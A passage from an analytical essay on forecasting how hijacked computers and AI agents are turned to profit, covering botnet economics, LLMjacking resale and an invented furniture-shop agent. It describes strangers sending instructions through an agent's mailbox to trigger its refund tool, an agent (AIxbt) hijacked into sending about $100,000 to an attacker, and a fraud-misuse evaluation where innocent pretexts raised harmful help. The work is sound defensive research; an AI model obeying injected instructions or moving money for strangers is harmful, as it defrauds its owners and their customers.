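eWeek found that the customers who did pay were companies and research institutions in specialised fields. Such customers could run the software on their own computers, which was a better substitute because they could trust the results. *Securely renting out your CPU with Linux*, an article from early 2005 on the Linux news site LWN, describes this problem in a new venture called CPUShare. Its long-term plan relied on special hardware, partly to keep a PC's owner from interfering with a buyer's calculations or looking at the data. When the service opened, sellers asked two euro cents an hour, and InformationWeek's *New Service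 Lets PC Users Sell Spare CPU Cycles* reported that no buyers had made a bid. CPUShare's founder admitted in *Got Some Spare CPU Cycles?* that finding buyers was "the million dollar question".

A botnet operator could have charged much less, but a low price wouldn't have made the results more trustworthy. The forecaster would therefore have crossed the processor off the list, and he would have been right for several years.

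Other people noticed the asset in 2005 and stopped at the same point. That July, a member of the security mailing list Bugtraq saw a web browser using 70–80% of his processor and wondered whether companies could run code on visitors' computers and sell the processing to other companies. Finley (2005), in *RE: A comment on using CPU resources*, replied that he was sure it was feasible. Coinhive later offered websites nearly the same arrangement, but a cryptocurrency network paid for the processing instead of a company.

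The routine can therefore find new ways to meet existing demand, but it can't find demand that doesn't exist yet. Bitcoin removed both obstacles that had defeated the start-ups, because miners needed no customers and anyone could check an answer with one quick calculation. A forecaster who had written "no buyer, and strangers' results are hard to check" next to the processor would have had a good idea of what to watch for. Repeating the steps once bitcoins could be sold for dollars would have added mining to the list.

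That is a good reason to keep the struck-out entries, but someone has to recheck them for changes, which Krebs and his readers failed to do in 2012. The test also favors the routine, because anyone who tries it today already knows which two entries matter.

### An invented customer-service agent

Suppose an online furniture shop uses an agent to answer customers. The agent reads and writes email from the shop's address, uses a browser to look up deliveries on couriers' websites, and has a monthly budget for model use. It runs in a data centre and cannot make payments. Researchers have already documented every kind of buyer in the table.

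| Asset | Kind of buyer | Buyer's substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model budget | Resellers of model access and their customers | Other stolen keys; cheap or free models | Keep, if a general-purpose key is within reach |
| Mailbox, for sending in bulk | Spammers | Botnets | Strike out |
| Mailbox, for writing to the shop's customers | Fraudsters who pose as companies | Imitation addresses | Keep |
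| Mailbox, for its stored messages | Traders in personal data; the shop itself, under threat of publication | Data from older leaks | Keep |
| Browser's network address | Proxy customers | Household connections | Strike out |
| Browser, for viewing and clicking advertisements | Advertisers, without knowing it | Infected phones and television boxes | Strike out at current model prices |
| Browser, for creating fake accounts and reviews | Sellers of fake accounts and popularity | Hired people; the seller's own agents | Strike out |

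The strongest candidate is fraud against the shop's own customers. Somebody waiting for a sofa will probably believe a message about it that comes from the shop's real address and mentions the right order. Even a fraudster who imitates the address can't easily imitate the conversation. This fraud exploits the shop's reputation with its existing customers, which would be easy to leave out of a list of technical resources.

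The agent's model budget is less likely to be resold than the news about LLMjacking suggests. The known resellers offered ordinary access to models, while someone who could reach the model only through the agent would get slow answers from a system set up to talk about furniture, and the shop might keep a record of them. The budget becomes worth reselling if the agent's software also holds a key that works elsewhere, so the shop can remove most of this risk by limiting what the key can do.

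The browser entries fail mainly because botnets already do the same jobs more cheaply. A television box in a botnet loads an advertisement for almost nothing, whereas an agent spends part of its model budget on every page. The network address entry fails only because the agent runs in a data centre, and it would become viable if the shop moved the agent to an employee's home computer.

Much of this is judgement, especially about substitutes, because criminals don't publish the alternatives they use. Another forecaster might keep fake reviews on the list because the shop would be paying for the model, so it makes sense for two people to fill in the table separately and argue about the differences.

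### When the shop adds a refund tool

Suppose the shop now lets the agent issue refunds. This permission changes the list more than anything else the agent has, because an outsider could get money directly, without having to find a buyer. Whether they profit depends on whether they could keep the money. A refund to a bank card goes through companies that know whose account it is and can often reverse the payment.

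If the agent can pay in cryptocurrency, much of that protection disappears. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that this creates a new category of harm. No bank stands between the two parties, so nobody can normally stop or reverse a payment or freeze an account, and the recipient appears only as an unnamed address. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and pay out automatically when someone meets their conditions, also let people who don't trust each other do business. This could help a criminal, or an agent, recruit suppliers.

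Marino and Juels mention two relevant losses. AIxbt, an agent that owned cryptocurrency, sent about $100,000 of it to an attacker who had fed it commands. As in the two earlier cases, an outsider took over a deployed agent, but this time the amount lost is given. Another agent, Lobstar Wilde, tried to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000 by mistake. No attacker was involved, but a forecaster should expect people to look for agents that make such errors.

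They also present arguments against their position. Most thieves eventually want ordinary money, and the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into it can identify customers. Issuers of stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, can freeze some funds. A sceptic could also say that these are familiar cryptocurrency crimes committed with a new kind of software. That would help forecasters, because the buyers and cash-out routes would already be well documented. The owner can also limit the asset's value by capping the agent's spending or requiring a person to sign each transfer.

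Agents are gaining more tools for taking actions, including making payments. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something. Over the period, the share of downloads that went to tools that change something rose from 27% to 65%. The number of servers offering payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

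The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold while the total number of tools grew 36-fold over the same months, so payments seem only to have kept pace with tools overall. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, as Stein acknowledges, because they record installations, often by developers trying something out. Only about a fifth of the servers had download figures.

The collection is still useful as an early warning. In December 2024, somebody published an unofficial tool for connecting agents to Google Calendar, and Anthropic and OpenAI built the same connection into their own products four and eight months later, respectively. A forecaster who watches public collections of tools can therefore sometimes work through the steps for a permission months before most agents have it. This method will stop working if agents start writing their own tools as they need them.

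Stein also points out that an agent that reads the open web is more likely to meet hostile instructions, but can carry them out only if it also has a tool for acting. A forecaster who examines tools one at a time will miss uses that need two of them, such as a stranger writing to the shop's agent through its mailbox to get money from its refund tool. Three tools make three pairs and ten make 45, so for an agent with many tools it is sensible to pair only those that take in text from strangers with those that send, spend or delete.

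### Crime scripts and target checklists

Methods from criminology can add entries that the four steps leave out. One is the crime script, which breaks an offence into stages, from preparation to what happens afterwards. *Understanding eWhoring* (2019) studies an online fraud in which offenders pose as someone selling sexual images or chat. It uses a standard nine-scene script devised by the criminologist Derek Cornish, and the last two scenes come after the crime.

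Those last scenes are the most useful to a forecaster because they cover how the money is collected. Writing out the furniture shop fraud as a script shows that the fraudster needs an account to receive customers' payments and someone to move the money on. An entry with an empty scene isn't yet a monetization path. The study notes that Levchenko and colleagues analysed spam in much the same way.

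Scripts are good at describing crimes that have already happened. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) uses them to help language models recognise scams from part of a conversation. Its researchers tested which sequences of a scammer's moves recurred more often than chance, then paired the scam conversations with an equal number in which a real police officer issues a summons. This is a sensible way to catch known scams, but it isn't evidence that scripts help anyone predict new ones.

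Environmental criminology focuses more on the circumstances that make a crime easy than on the character of the criminal. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) reviews its theories and matches them to online crime. One theory holds that a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of anyone able to prevent it. For an agent, this adds the question of who would notice misuse. If a shop's agent answers email overnight while the staff sleep, nobody is watching it for a third of the day.

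The review also describes two checklists for judging targets. VIVA stands for value, inertia, visibility and accessibility. CRAVED, which covers goods that thieves like to steal, stands for concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable. "Disposable" means that the thief can sell the item, so it repeats the earlier question about buyers. "Enjoyable" is a surprising criterion, but it would have helped forecast demand for model access, which some people wanted for role-play. "Removable" fits badly, because people who hijack an agent or a PC usually use it where it is.

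Ife and colleagues also discuss displacement, in which a crime that defenders have blocked moves to another place, method or target. Online criminals can move with almost no effort. Thomas and colleagues cite a botnet whose operator advertised several kinds of product and switched between them as the market changed. A forecaster can take each surviving entry, suppose the owner has blocked it, and ask what the same intruder would do with the agent next. In the shop's case, an intruder who could no longer write to customers would still have the customers' stored messages.

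The review doesn't test whether any of these theories predicts a new crime. It draws parallels, such as between stealing car number plates and stealing online identities, but these are easy to find once both crimes exist. Analogy with past cases has the same weakness, although its record can be checked. Since earlier forecasters were weakest on the resale of captured resources, someone working by analogy should consider how an agent could be used for each botnet business, especially proxies and the sale of access by the thousand.

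### Expert panels and lists written by models

A panel brings in people who know different buyers, but the 2019 exercise at University College London shows how much 31 of them can miss. There is better evidence on small teams that look for threats to a piece of software. Mead (2018), in *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, reports on a study at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute with more than 250 participants, from beginners to professionals. Teams looked for threats to a drone and to an aircraft maintenance app using three methods:

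- STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of six kinds of threat, such as impersonation and tampering.
- Security Cards, a deck that prompts people to brainstorm about attackers' motives, resources and methods.
- Persona non grata, in which a team invents a particular attacker and works out what he would do.

No method led teams to report most of the valid threats. The cards turned up the most kinds of threat, but results varied widely between teams. Inventing an attacker turned up fewer kinds, but results were more consistent. Mead and her colleagues therefore proposed brainstorming with the cards first and then discarding the attackers who seemed unrealistic.

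The study judged teams partly by how many of the professionals' threats they found. Some teams reported many threats that weren't on the professionals' list, and Mead says these may have been mistakes or just unusual. A forecaster cares most about the unusual ones, but the study gives no way to tell them from the mistakes. The methods also look for anything that could go wrong, not only what would be profitable. None of STRIDE's six categories concerns money, so a team that uses it still has to identify the buyers itself.

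Language models can produce long lists with little effort. *AegisShield* (2025) compared threats written by a model with experts' descriptions in 15 case studies, scoring their similarity in meaning. On a scale where 1 would be identical, it counted 0.7 or more as a close match. In most of the case studies, most batches of output contained at least one close match. This is a low bar, and the close matches averaged only 0.72 to 0.77.

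Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) reported less encouraging results in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*. They tested eight language models, some of them small, in 52 configurations on sorting threats to 5G phone networks into STRIDE's categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough to make them reliable. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better, and sorting threats is a different task from thinking of them.

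Resemblance to an expert's list is the wrong standard here, because a model that matched the lists of 2009 perfectly would have left out mining. A fairer test would be whether a model trained only on text from before a use appeared could name that use. Until someone runs that test, models are best used to suggest entries, which people then check for buyers and substitutes. Bandcampro's agent pointed out an idle machine he could use, which is a small sign that models can suggest entries.

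### Adversarial exercises and the UK fraud tests

In an adversarial exercise, defenders play the criminal and see how far they get. The largest recent one on fraud is described in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), also from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers tested whether 14 language models would give useful help with romance scams, impersonating a chief executive, and identity theft.

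The team divided each crime into six stages: planning, gathering information about targets, faking identities or documents, dealing with the victim, avoiding detection, and reaching more victims. At each stage they sent the model a fixed question and a fixed follow-up, so a full conversation had 12 questions. Police and policy experts checked the scenarios. The questions came in versions for criminals with different skills, and either stated the criminal purpose openly or gave an innocent reason such as security research. The team ran 1,674 conversations, which produced 20,088 answers.

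Another model graded each answer from 1 to 6 on whether a criminal could use it directly and, separately, on whether it gave more than an ordinary web search would.

| Result | Directly usable | More than a web search |
|---|---|---|
| Answers scoring 1 or 2 (refused or generic) | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| Answers scoring 4 or more | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| Answers scoring 4 or more, from models with safety training removed | 22.5% | 10.7% |

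The choice of model and the wording both mattered a great deal. Giving an innocent reason raised the average score by 0.86 points on the first scale and 1.20 on the second. The criminal's supposed skill hardly mattered. Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave little practical help unless someone made a serious effort to get around their safeguards.

The team acknowledges that it tried only simple ways of getting around the safeguards, covered only text, and relied on experts' opinions of what a web search would find instead of having people search. The newest models it tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also more than a year old. The larger problem for forecasting repurposed agents is that the team chose crimes that were already common and wrote the questions in advance, so no answer could have revealed a crime that nobody had thought of. CAISI's hijacking tests had the same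 limit, because the testers picked the malicious tasks.

The fraud tests also measured the information a criminal could get from a model, whereas the danger with the furniture shop's agent is in the actions it could take. The tested models had no mailbox, customers or money. A model that refuses to explain romance scams might still send a polite email about a late sofa as part of a fraud. Finally, the six stages do not include a separate one for the cash-out.

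One way to find new uses might be to give a team control of a copy of the agent, with invented customers and play money, and ask them to get as much value out of it as they can. They would have to name a real kind of buyer for anything they took. A fraud investigator might be more useful on the team than another programmer, because investigators know what people pay for.

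## Estimating which uses would pay

A use that passes the four steps has an asset, a buyer and no obviously better substitute, but it may still earn too little to attract anyone. A defender who can't guard against everything needs to know which uses would pay best. Rough estimates are usually good enough to rank them, as long as they are all in the same units.

### The formula

A convenient unit is one machine, account or agent for one day. What a criminal gains from it is:

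gain = income × share kept − price ÷ days it lasts − cost of attention

- Income is what the final payer hands over, such as an advertiser or a customer buying pills.
- The share kept is the part that reaches the operator after shops, advertising networks and money handlers have taken theirs.
- The price is what the operator pays to acquire the unit. Dividing it by the days the unit lasts gives the daily cost of replacing it.
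- The cost of attention is what the operator loses when a use makes the owner, a bank or the police more likely to step in.

The operator then compares the gain with what the same unit would earn in its next best use. Huang applies this idea to currencies that share a mining formula. On 1 January 2014, the calculations that earned $1 of Dogecoin would have earned 61 cents of Litecoin, so choosing Dogecoin gained the miner only 39 cents.

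Two uses of a botnet compete only if they need the same resource, and mining and spam need different ones. Huang therefore sorts botnet uses into three classes. A use is absolutely profitable if its revenue alone would cover the cost of a botnet, marginally profitable if it only earns extra money from an existing botnet, and otherwise unprofitable.

### Why mining looked finished in 2013

In November 2013 a cheap PC earned 0.3 cents a day from Bitcoin, and a new infection cost 0.5 to 1 cent in Asia or 10 to 18 cents in the United States. Whether mining could cover that cost depended on how long the infection lasted. Huang had no reliable data on this but guessed from spikes in botnets' mining income that the median infection lasted about a week.

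Figures for the ZeroAccess botnet suggest something similar. Sophos estimated that the operators had about a million machines available at any one time (The Register, 2012). Slides by Wyke (2013) give an average of 140,000 a day for the whole botnet in 2012, which appears to be a count of new infections. If the botnet stayed roughly the same size, it lost machines as fast as it gained them, so the average machine stayed in it for about seven days.

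Spread over a week, the price of an Asian machine came to about 0.1 cents a day, and that of an American one to 1.4 to 2.6 cents. Mining alone could therefore still cover the cost of the cheapest machines in November 2013, but not the American ones. By February 2014, when 10,000 PCs earned less than $10 a day, mining barely covered the cheapest. The trend also looked bad. In their slides, Huang and colleagues show the income from one of their own processors falling from 20 cents a day to 0.2 cents.

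Earnings differ widely between machines, which these averages don't show. A PC with a good graphics card could earn 7.8 cents a day, so if one machine in ten had such a card, a botnet of 10,000 would have earned $106 a day instead of $31.

A higher coin price did not reverse the verdict. With everything else as it was in November 2013, the cheap PC would have earned a cent a day again if a bitcoin had cost about $3,500. The price later passed that level, and in August 2017 a block brought its finder 12.5 bitcoins, worth $50,000. But according to Huang, a PC making ten million guesses a second would by then have needed more than 100,000 centuries, on average, to find one. It would have earned less than 0.0014 cents a day, compared with 0.8 cents for the same PC in 2013. The price had nearly quadrupled, but the PC's income had fallen more than 500-fold because miners had bought so many specialised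 chips.

Botnet mining became profitable again because Litecoin and later Monero removed most of the lead that specialised chips had over ordinary PCs. One botnet collected 6,700 litecoins, mostly between December 2012 and March 2013. Later, the two wallets from the Freebuf campaign received about $8 and $19 in Monero per network address. Spread over the four and a half years that the Monero study covers, that is 0.5 to 1.2 cents a day per address, but the machines probably earned it much faster. A forecaster in 2013 could have noted that mining would pay again if people would buy a coin that ordinary processors mine nearly as well as specialised chips.

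### Four botnet businesses side by side

Putman and colleagues used earlier case studies to model the monthly accounts of four botnet businesses. The last column here shows each business's revenue per machine per day, assuming a 30-day month.

| Use | Machines | Monthly revenue | Monthly profit | Revenue per machine per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks for hire | 30,000 | $26,000 | About $20,000 | 3 cents |
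| Spam | 10,000 | $300,000 | At least $288,000 | $1 |
| Bank fraud | 30,000 | $18.8 million | At least $18.2 million | $21 |
| Click fraud | 140,000 | Under $25 million | Under $24.2 million | Up to $6 |

They assumed costs of 3% of revenue for money handlers, up to $2,400 a month for hosting, and 9.35 cents to reinfect each machine every month. The 9.35 cents is the midpoint between the lowest and highest advertised prices for installations. They concluded that set-up costs were at most 1.1% of monthly revenue in three of the four businesses.

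That conclusion depends on the revenue figures, which vary widely in quality. The figure for attacks is the best because it is a real service's median monthly revenue over two years. Attacks are also the only business in which the cost of machines matters much. If machines last a week instead of a month, profit falls from about $20,000 to $10,800.

The spam figure comes from annual sales of $3.5 million, the same number Kanich and colleagues calculated for Storm by assuming it never paused. Their measured average of $7,000 a day would give 70 cents per machine, or 35 cents if an affiliate program kept half. The number of machines is also doubtful. Putman and colleagues describe a botnet that sent 360 million messages an hour, roughly ten times the rate of Storm's pharmacy campaign, so the sales figure and the machine count may come from different botnets.

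The bank fraud figure is the hardest to use. The 30,000 "bots" appear in the list of case studies as 30,000 "targets", so they may be only the people who lost money. Including the infected machines that yielded nothing would lower the $21, perhaps by a lot. The 3% allowance for moving stolen money is also small, because a thief can use each money mule only once or twice.

### Where the click-fraud figure comes from

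The estimate of $25 million a month starts from one infected computer. Researchers for Kindsight Security Labs' *Malware Report Q3 2012* (2012) watched a machine in the ZeroAccess botnet click on 140 advertisements in 24 hours. An advertising expert judged that advertisers would probably have paid for 18 of those clicks. At five cents a click, the machine would earn 90 cents a day. Kindsight estimated that the botnet had more than two million machines, about half of which clicked on advertisements while the rest mined bitcoins. A million machines earning 90 cents each would bring in $900,000 a day.

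The revenue figure in the model of Putman and colleagues has two errors. An estimate of advertisers' losses is used as the operators' revenue, although middlemen take part of that money. The losses caused by a million machines are also attributed to only 140,000, which raises the figure from 90 cents to $6 a machine. The 140,000 may come from Wyke's slide, which gives that number per day, though nobody has confirmed this.

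Kindsight Security Labs and Pearce and colleagues nearly agree on the price of a click but disagree on the number of paid clicks. The advertising network that worked with Pearce and colleagues estimated the price at 10 to 30 cents, after a discount for traffic that rarely led to a sale, and Pearce and colleagues used the lower end. Estimates of paid clicks were 18 million a day when scaled up from one machine and one million when scaled up from a large network's records. The lower count gives $100,000 a day, or about 5 cents a day for each of 1.9 million machines. If half of that reached the operators, which is a guess, they kept 2.6 cents per machine per day.

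The Register reported Sophos's estimate that the botnet could make more than $100,000 a day at full capacity, or about 10 cents for each of a million machines. Second-hand versions of Sophos's figures are confusing. Pearce and colleagues cite the company for up to $2.7 million a month from click fraud, while Kindsight Security Labs cites it for over $2.7 million a year from mining.

ZeroAccess also shows why the next best use matters. According to Huang, its operators could set a machine to do only one task, so a machine that mined in late 2013 earned a fraction of a cent and gave up a few cents from click fraud. F-Secure, a security company, says that botnet operators preferred click fraud because it had a track record going back to 2006, and that ZeroAccess's operators paid the highest commissions for infecting American machines.

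Even an operator who could run both click fraud and mining on one machine had to consider that mining slows a computer down, which might make the owner notice. Click fraud alone, at 2.6 cents a day, earns 18.4 cents in a week. If mining adds 0.3 cents a day but makes the owner clean the machine one day sooner, six days of both earn only 17.7 cents. In 2012, when mining brought in more than a cent a day, adding it would have been worth losing the day.

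### Halving and doubling the inputs

None of these inputs is known to within a factor of two, so a forecaster should check whether errors of that size would change the ranking of uses. The table gives the gain in cents per machine per day, assuming that every machine costs 9.35 cents and lasts a week. The starting incomes, after subtracting other people's shares, are 35 cents for spam, 2.6 for click fraud, 2.5 for attacks and 0.3 for Bitcoin mining in November 2013. The table omits bank fraud because nobody knows how many machines it took.

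| Use | Starting estimate | Income halved | Income doubled | Machines last half as long | Machines last twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 33.7 | 16.2 | 68.7 | 32.3 | 34.3 |
| Click fraud | 1.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Attacks for hire | 1.2 | −0.1 | 3.7 | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| Bitcoin mining | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 | −0.4 |

Doubling the price of a machine has the same effect as halving its life. Spam ranks first and mining last throughout. Click fraud and attacks are so close that a small error in either estimate would reverse their order, so a forecaster should treat them as tied.

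Only much larger errors change the order. If the spam sales came from 100,000 machines, spam would earn 3.5 cents a machine and lead only narrowly. If click fraud brought in $6 a machine, it would be far ahead even after middlemen took half. Checking where a number came from therefore improves a ranking more than refining the formula does.

These estimates are also averages, so they don't show how much an extra machine would earn. Doubling a spam botnet doesn't double the number of people who want pills, whereas twice as many mining machines earn about twice as much until the botnet is a large part of the whole mining network. An operator with plenty of machines may therefore reasonably put the extra ones to a use that ranks lower.

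### What stolen model access is worth

Sysdig calculated that LLMjacking could cost a victim $46,000 a day in the worst case. A thief earns less because he has to sell at a discount and may not find buyers for everything he could sell.

The discount is the easier part to estimate. The storefront that Cohen and Fogel found charged 40–60% less than the normal price, so it took in at most 40 to 60 cents for each dollar billed to the victim. Other uses of stolen resources also bring in less than the victims lose.

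| Case | Victims' loss | Operators' income | Income per dollar lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroAccess's traced mining | $19,710 in electricity | $8,291 | 42 cents |
| BMControl's mining | $65,043 in electricity | $46,301 | 71 cents |
| ZeroAccess's click fraud | About $100,000 a day | At most $70,000 a day | At most 70 cents |
| Resold model access | The normal price of what buyers use | 40–60% of that price | At most 40 to 60 cents |

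At the storefront's prices, the worst-case account could bring in $18,400 to $27,600 a day if buyers used all of it, day and night. Nobody has published how much they actually use. If they used 1% to 10% of the maximum, the thief would take in roughly $200 to $2,800 a day. Those percentages are a guess, so the range is useful mainly for showing how far $46,000 is from a typical income.

Another clue to the size of the trade is Clark's statement that by 2025 black-market services were passing on "billions of stolen tokens". Companies charge for models by the token, which is a piece of text. When Carlini and colleagues ran recordings through a strong model in 2025, they paid up to $15 for about 3.6 million tokens, or about $4 per million. At that rate, a billion tokens would cost $4,000 from the provider and $1,600 to $2,500 from the storefront. Prices differ enormously between models, but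 "billions of tokens" could easily mean thousands of dollars rather than millions.

A thief who sells more usage from a stolen account runs up a bigger bill, so the owner notices sooner. A thief who understood this would sell a little from many accounts, which is a reason for defenders to watch for small unexplained increases in a bill as well as large ones.

Access to exposed servers that run free models is probably worth much less. Clark cites a count of about 175,000 such servers in more than 130 countries, and few people will pay much for something so plentiful. Attackers could also use a small commercial model for little money. The attack tool Clark studied made hundreds of model calls per attack. Carlini and colleagues paid $60 to $100 to run half a million emails through a small commercial model, so several hundred calls of that length would cost a few cents, and calls a hundred times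 as long would cost a few dollars. An attacker may want a free server more to avoid having an account in his name than to save money.

### Many small victims

So far the income per machine has been a property of the use, because criminals treat every machine alike. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could change this. They write the value of an attack as:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the weakness and preparing the attack

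Criminals go after popular software because the cost of preparing an attack doesn't fall in proportion to the number of users. A model could raise the profit per victim by reading each victim's files, and could lower the cost of preparation by finding flaws cheaply.

Carlini and colleagues tested both possibilities with the models of early 2025. The last column is the model cost divided by the number of useful finds.

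| Material searched | Model cost | Found | Cost per find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a million Enron emails, for passwords | $60 to $100 | More than 600 passwords | 10 to 17 cents |
| The same emails, for private relationships | Several thousand dollars | One extramarital affair | Several thousand dollars |
| 680 Enron phone recordings | Up to $15 | Three clear signs of wrongdoing | $5 |
| A million images from the web | About $10,000 | 12 with real financial details | About $830 |
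| 200 little-used browser extensions | $270 | 19 confirmed flaws, three of them serious | $14, or $90 for a serious one |

The costs vary widely, and at those prices only some of these searches look worthwhile. Searching for an affair would have had to bring in several thousand dollars per success to break even, which makes it a poor way to target ordinary people but perhaps a good way to target executives. The image search was uneconomic, as the researchers said. But they expected all of these costs to fall, and a hundredfold drop, which they had already seen for the password task, would bring the search for an affair down to tens of dollars per success.

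The browser extensions each had fewer than 1,000 users. The researchers estimated that a criminal who spends $1,000 preparing an attack needs several thousand victims to profit. If preparation cost $90, several hundred might be enough. But $90 is an underestimate, because people had to check all 54 flaws that the model reported, and the model couldn't turn its findings into working attacks. The difficulty of producing working attacks has since become less of a limit. Clark describes an attacker whose agent, in May 2026, got from one published flaw to a company's internal database in four steps.

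Carlini and colleagues translated 1,000 documents, half of which contained passwords. A conventional search tool found only 21 passwords in the Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin versions, less than a tenth of what it found in English. The model's results varied by no more than 6% between languages. People who were protected because criminals' tools handled their language badly are losing that protection. The model's mistakes don't protect victims much either, because if a tenth of the attempts fail, the criminal loses only about a tenth of the value.

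The evidence for the email results is weaker than the precise numbers make it look. The Enron emails are more than 20 years old, and the researchers warn that people now send far fewer passwords by email. The comparison between methods should be more reliable than the number of passwords.

For a botnet operator, the $60 to $100 comes to 40 to 67 cents for each of the 150 mailboxes. That is two to four times what a machine would earn from click fraud in its week of life, so reading everyone's email made sense only if the average mailbox yielded more than it cost to read. If the price of models fell far enough, an operator would read the email on every machine.

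### Ranking the furniture shop's risks

The same arithmetic can rank the remaining uses of the furniture shop's agent. Suppose the shop limits the model budget to $20 a day. An intruder could then make at most $8 to $12 a day by reselling it, however high the demand. If a fraudster instead used the mailbox to persuade a customer to send $800 for a sofa to the wrong account, and kept half after paying whoever moves the money, that single fraud would bring in $400, as much as at least 33 days of resale.

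If the fraudster's $400 is halved and the $12 a day is doubled, the fraud still pays more as long as it succeeds more than about once every eight days. The ranking is uncertain because it depends on how often customers would fall for the fraud, which nobody knows. The shop should protect messages about payment first, for example by never changing bank details by email and telling customers so. Limiting the model budget is even cheaper, and it caps the loss from misuse of that budget even if the forecast is wrong.

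## Setting probabilities and dates, and revising them

A defender can't tell how soon to expect a use just from an estimate of what it would earn. Criminals took years to start widely selling access to home internet connections, and some uses that looked promising never caught on. A forecaster therefore needs to give each use a probability and a date, and to word the forecast so that other people can later agree on whether it came true.

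### A question that can be settled

Nobody could settle the question "Will criminals make money from hijacked AI agents?", because people would disagree about what counts as hijacked, how much money is enough and who has to show it. A better version fixes the path, the threshold, the evidence and the deadline:

*By 31 December 2028, will at least three unrelated groups each have received $10,000 or more in total by getting other people's AI agents to make payments? Court records, traced payments and researchers' reports of payments count if they appear by 31 December 2029. Two people with no stake in the answer decide, and the answer is no unless both say yes.*

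The threshold of three groups makes "several" specific, so a yes would mean the path is established. A threshold of one group would only test whether the path has been sighted, and we already know it has, because the agent AIxbt sent an attacker about $100,000 in cryptocurrency.

The dollar amount matters as much as the number of groups. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) reports that the ransomware family CryptoTorLocker2015 collected $15,068 in bitcoin, while Netwalker collected $28.3 million. Both pass a $10,000 threshold, which tests whether a path works at all, but only Netwalker passes a $1 million threshold, which tests whether the path has become a big business.

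Forecasts of repurposing for profit shouldn't count activity that earns no income. *Malicious cryptocurrency miners* (2019) describes a botnet of hijacked Raspberry Pis (cheap hobby computers) that kept mining Monero after the pool's operator blocked the payouts, so the mining benefited the pool and earned the criminals nothing. The paper gives the botnet's size as 3,000 machines or more, but it also reports 2,400 guesses a second for the whole botnet and 8 to 10 for each machine, which implies 240 to 300 machines. A forecast question about the number of machines could therefore have been settled wrongly.

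Researchers can sometimes estimate income without a confession. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (2019) cites an estimate by Stone-Gross and colleagues that the owners of the Cutwail botnet made a profit of $1.7 million to $4.2 million in about a year. But such work takes time, and the first large study of botnet mining came out more than two and a half years after the first mining malware. Allowing a year for publication will therefore miss some cases, so a "no" would mean only that nobody had documented three groups by then.

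### How long earlier paths took

The table shows how long each path took to become established once its asset was saleable, meaning that there was a buyer and a way to collect the money. The table gives a range where the record only narrows the date to a period.

| Path | Asset saleable from | First sighting | Established | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam through home PCs | Unknown | By 2003 | By 2003 | Unknown |
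| Sale of infected machines | 2003, to spammers | 2004 | 2005 to 2009 | 2 to 6 |
| Sale of proxy connections | 2003, to spammers | 2004 | 2005 to 2008 | 2 to 5 |
| Click fraud | 2003, when Google began sharing advertising revenue with ordinary websites | 2005 | 2005 to 2008 | 2 to 5 |
| Ransom for files | 2005 at the latest, through e-gold | 2005 | 2009 to 2012 | 4 to 7 |
| Bitcoin mining | 2010, when exchanges opened | June 2011 | 2012 | 2 |
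| Monero mining | 2014 | September 2014 | 2016 to 2018 | 2 to 4 |
| Resale of model access | Late 2022, after ChatGPT's release | May 2024 | Probably 2025 or early 2026 | 2 to 3 |
| Rigged online polls | Unknown | 2005 | Not so far | |
| Bandwidth-sharing rewards | Unknown | 2021 | Not so far | |
| Traffic-exchange credits | Unknown | January 2024 | Not so far | |

The date for Bitcoin mining comes from Huang and colleagues, who wrote in February 2014 that mining had risen over the previous 18 months. Mining had one of the shortest lags, perhaps because miners didn't have to find customers.

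All seven known lags are about two years or longer, and most are probably between two and five. However, the starting dates are judgements made in hindsight. For example, the lag for paid model access would be longer if we counted it as saleable from when developers could first buy it, before ChatGPT. The dates in the "Established" column also depend on when somebody noticed, but this bias matters little here because the question above also depends on when somebody publishes.

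Around 2025, as payment tools began to spread, agents' ability to pay became something that could be sold. If criminals move as fast as they did on the earlier paths, stealing it would become an established practice between about 2027 and 2030.

### A starting probability

The sample question concerns a path that has already been sighted, so the forecaster needs to know how often sighted paths become established. Ten rows have a first sighting to count from. Two of those ten paths became established within three years of their first sighting: Bitcoin mining and, probably, the resale of model access. Ransom, rigged polls and bandwidth-sharing rewards did not. Traffic-exchange credits will also have missed the three-year mark if nothing changes by January 2027. The dates for the other four are too imprecise to tell.

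If half of the four uncertain cases count as successes, the success rate is four in ten. But few failed ideas are recorded, so the true number of attempts must be higher. With one unrecorded failure for every case in the table, the rate falls to four in 20, or 20%.

That is a reasonable starting probability for the sample question, whose deadline comes between three and four years after AIxbt's loss, but it is uncertain. The rate is 60% if all four uncertain paths succeeded and no failures are missing, and 10% if all four failed and half the attempts went unrecorded. The assumption about missing failures affects the rate about as much as the imprecise dates do.

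The forecaster should also give probabilities for other dates, such as 10% by the end of 2027 and 35% by the end of 2030. A later date cannot have a lower probability than an earlier one, which is a useful check on guesses made separately.

### Are botnets a fair comparison?

The 20% figure is useful only if agents are enough like infected computers. The comparison has some support, since people who hijack AI services have mostly looked for the same kinds of buyers as botnet operators and need the same ways of moving the proceeds.

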